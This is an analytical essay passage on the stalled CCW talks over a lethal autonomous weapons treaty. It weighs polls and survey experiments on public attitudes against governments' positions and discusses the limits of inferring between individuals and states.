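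They have two years to do so, and the result could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Working on an instrument goes slightly further than working on its elements. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told reporters that the talks should establish which weapons international law can forbid and which it can only regulate, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). But any party, including Russia and the United States, can still veto what the talks decide.

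All this fits Rosendorf's expectation that states with the technology would resist. It is weaker evidence on whether campaigners caused the deadlock by insisting on prohibition. The majority asked for a mixture of prohibition and regulation, then dropped its demand that the instrument be binding, and Russia still refused. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. If that was true, softer demands from campaigners would not have been enough that week, though they might have swayed the United States or South Korea. This is hard to tell under a consensus rule, because once Russia has refused, other reluctant governments need not reveal how far they would have gone. The outcome also cannot test the findings on humanitarian orientation or arms control habits, since the least willing government determined it.

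Supporters of a treaty could start negotiations without Russia's consent. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all countries (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Rosert and Sauer recommended a similar approach in 2020. Since 98 states supported a binding instrument in Geneva, there may be enough votes, though some states may hesitate to start a process that the main military powers reject. The majority also could not make Israel, Russia, South Korea or the United States join the resulting treaty.

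## Whether public opinion explains government positions

Governments' positions on a ban might reflect public opinion. None of the predictors Rosendorf reports measures public opinion, so the comparison of states does not rule this out. If so, people in countries whose governments support a ban should dislike autonomous weapons more than people elsewhere, and the link between public opinion and government position should be strongest in democracies, where leaders depend on voters.

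### The campaign's polls

In December 2018 the polling company Ipsos surveyed people in 26 countries about autonomous weapons. On average, 61% opposed their use, 22% supported it and 17% were unsure. Human Rights Watch reported that opposition was 74% in South Korea, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States, although all three governments had refused to support treaty negotiations a month earlier. In Israel, whose government had also refused, 41% opposed the use of these weapons and 41% supported it, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

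Ipsos repeated the poll in 28 countries, mostly in late 2020, and again found 61% opposed (*Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). Human Rights Watch gave the figure as 62%, possibly because the campaign's list of countries omits Saudi Arabia, which Ipsos included.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots paid for both polls and used them to press for a treaty. The wording does not seem especially slanted. Ipsos told respondents that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike current drones. It then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". But Ipsos did not tell respondents how accurate the weapons would be or whether an enemy would have them, and it did not mention a ban. A person could dislike the weapons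 and still want their own government to be free to build them.

YouGov conducted another poll for the campaign in October 2019, and 73% of the Europeans surveyed favored a ban. The countries polled included Belgium, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Ireland and Italy, according to Human Rights Watch (2019). None of those six governments was among the 30 that supported a ban.

The 2020 poll allows a rough check on whether governments follow public opinion. Six of the 28 countries polled were among the 30 whose governments wanted a ban: Argentina, Brazil, China, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Opposition to the weapons averages 62% in those six countries and 61% in the other 22, based on the national figures in Stop Killer Robots' *Opposition to killer robots remains strong*. Public opposition therefore barely distinguishes governments that wanted a ban from those that did not.

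Public opinion is a slightly better guide to which governments oppose any treaty. The 2020 poll covered nine of the 12 countries listed as opponents in January 2026. Public opposition to the weapons averaged 57% in those nine countries, compared with 64% in the other 19. India, where only 36% of respondents opposed the weapons, accounts for more than a third of that gap. The Indian government's opposition to a treaty therefore matches the poll, though Ipsos warns that its Indian sample was more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

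Brazil's government, for example, acted before it had majority public support. In 2018 it proposed treaty negotiations and was already calling for a ban, although only 46% of Brazilian respondents opposed the weapons. Two years later, 62% did.

Opinion can also follow policy. In China, public opposition to killer robots rose by 24 percentage points between January 2017 and December 2018, and during that period the government called for a ban on their use. Official statements may have influenced respondents, or the change may have come from an unrepresentative sample. Either way, agreement between a government and its public would not show which changed its position first.

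Rosendorf found that democracies were less likely than mixed regimes to support a ban. This also casts doubt on the idea that governments follow public opinion, since most people in most of the surveyed countries oppose the weapons, and democracies should be especially responsive to that opposition. One possible reason for the finding is that few voters care enough about the subject to vote against a government over it.

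### How firm the opposition is

Americans give different answers about AI weapons depending on the question. In a September 2025 Gallup poll, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In February 2026, 49% favored researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them and 21% favored deployment, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). A month later, 66% wanted military safeguards, according to ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026), but the question combined autonomous weapons with domestic mass surveillance, so the result doesn't show which worried people more.

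Experiments can show what changes people's opinions, because researchers give randomly assigned groups different information and compare their answers. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran such an experiment for *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), with 999 American adults recruited online in June 2022. Participants read a scenario about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The commander had found a suspected training camp in a village and could attack it with either a drone controlled by a human pilot or one that chose its own target. Participants said which drone they preferred.

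The control group read only that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents. Other groups also read how the two drones' risks compared, based on supposed data from earlier operations.

| Information about the risk of hitting civilians | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
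| Modestly higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 | about 66% |

Only the 7% figure comes from the article. The others come from multiplying the odds in turn, and they are approximate because the regressions may also adjust for participants' characteristics.

Preferences changed most when the autonomous drone gained a modest advantage, and a larger advantage had no statistically significant further effect. Yet most people chose the human pilot when the risks were equal, and roughly a third seem to have done so even when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of the aversion to autonomous weapons therefore has little to do with accuracy.

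People tend to assume that an autonomous drone would make more mistakes than a piloted one. In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the same scenario without any risk figures. On average, they estimated the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. The control group's 7% partly reflects this assumption, and evidence of better performance could change it. But participants in the experiment received the comparison as fact. In a real war, governments and critics would argue over the data, so opinion might move much less.

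Accountability affected support for the autonomous drone less than campaigners might expect. Telling one group that the risks were equal and that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths did not significantly raise support. In another survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it.

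The results give only mixed support to Rosert and Sauer's advice to campaign on human dignity. When Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka contacted their original participants a month later, those who worried more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But that concern had much less effect on the choice when the autonomous drone was safer for civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, and more called the machine less ethical (41%) than less dignified. Two-thirds of opponents in the 2020 poll said that the weapons "cross a moral line", so many people may object on moral grounds without thinking of dignity.

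In *Mind over Metal*, the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann report a later preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what participants were told about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, which announced the findings in February 2026, reports that people responded similarly to risk information in all four countries and that the type of enemy made no significant difference. This makes it less likely that the American study found so much flexibility only because its targets were insurgents.

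Public opinion does not explain why China called for a ban on the use of autonomous weapons while the United States opposed any treaty. Chinese respondents supported these weapons more than respondents in the other three countries did, so if governments followed their publics, China would be less interested in a ban than the United States. China's narrow definition of the weapons makes the contrast between the two governments less sharp.

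A government could still be following public opinion if its citizens want the weapon when rivals have it. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *AI on the Battlefield?*, surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that support for such weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. But competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit military AI. People can want to match a rival and also want a treaty that restrains both sides, so even this more hawkish public opinion does not require Washington to refuse negotiations.

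### What predicts a person's view

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analyzing satellite images to using a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

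The best predictor of support across all six was the belief that AI is good for society. Each additional point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, holding the other predictors fixed. Each point of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force, went with 0.17 points more. People who saw more risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10. The researchers suggest that some respondents may consider AI dangerous and so want their own army to have it, but a survey at one point in time cannot test that explanation.

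Moral opposition to letting machines kill hardly predicted support across the six uses. It did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system, which was the least popular use in every country. Britain was the only country where that system's average rating, 3.89, fell below the scale's midpoint of 4. Italians gave it 4.65, even though they agreed fairly strongly (5.73 out of 7) that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Describing it as a "defense system" fighting enemy units probably raised support. People may reject the weapons in principle but accept a particular one that seems useful.

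These ratings don't match government positions either. Britain's public was the most skeptical of the autonomous system, but its government opposes a treaty. Italy's public was more accepting, but its government has called for treaty negotiations. Small differences between countries may reflect how speakers of different languages use the scale rather than differences in opinion.

The predictors of individual attitudes only loosely resemble Rosendorf's predictors for states. Moral opposition to machines killing is somewhat like a state's humanitarian orientation, and it predicts attitudes to fully autonomous weapons in the expected direction. People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, whereas states with high socialization in arms control regimes, a seemingly similar trait, were more likely to want a ban. These findings do not contradict each other,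 because the first concerns people's attitudes to a range of military tools and the second concerns governments' positions on prohibiting a weapon.

### Why states and people can show opposite patterns

The ecological fallacy is inferring how individuals behave from a pattern among groups. The reverse inference, from individuals to groups, can fail just as badly. The averages for the eight countries other than China in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues are a good example.

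| Country | Average hawkishness | Average support for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.94 | 4.61 |
| United States | 4.89 | 4.88 |
| Finland | 4.81 | 4.79 |
| France | 4.80 | 4.97 |
| Taiwan | 4.30 | 5.30 |
| Spain | 4.27 | 5.15 |
| Germany | 4.02 | 4.83 |
| Italy | 3.72 | 5.00 |

Within countries, more hawkish people tend to support military AI more. But average support is lower in the four most hawkish of these countries (4.81) than in the four least hawkish (5.07). Britain, for example, is more hawkish than Spain but no more supportive. This can happen because countries also differ in other ways, such as how useful people think AI is, and those differences can outweigh hawkishness.

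Only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI is between countries, and the rest is among people in the same country. On the seven-point scale, a typical country's average is about 0.3 points from the overall mean, while a typical person is about 1.25 points from their own country's average. Knowing why one German is more supportive than another does little to explain why Germany and the United States disagree in Geneva, though the small national differences could in principle still match governments' positions.

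Rosendorf's results also don't show what individuals think. Richer states are less likely to support a ban, but this doesn't mean that richer people are more favorable to autonomous weapons. A rich state may resist a ban because its companies can build the weapons, even if its wealthiest citizens find them repellent. The result on regime type has no equivalent for individual opinion, because regime type is a characteristic of states.

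The two kinds of study also differ because a government's position is not an average of its citizens' answers. Defense ministries, allies and arms manufacturers can influence it, and most citizens have probably never asked their government about the subject. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka caution that political elites and military personnel may see autonomous weapons quite differently from the general public. Those groups' views probably count for more when a government instructs its delegates.
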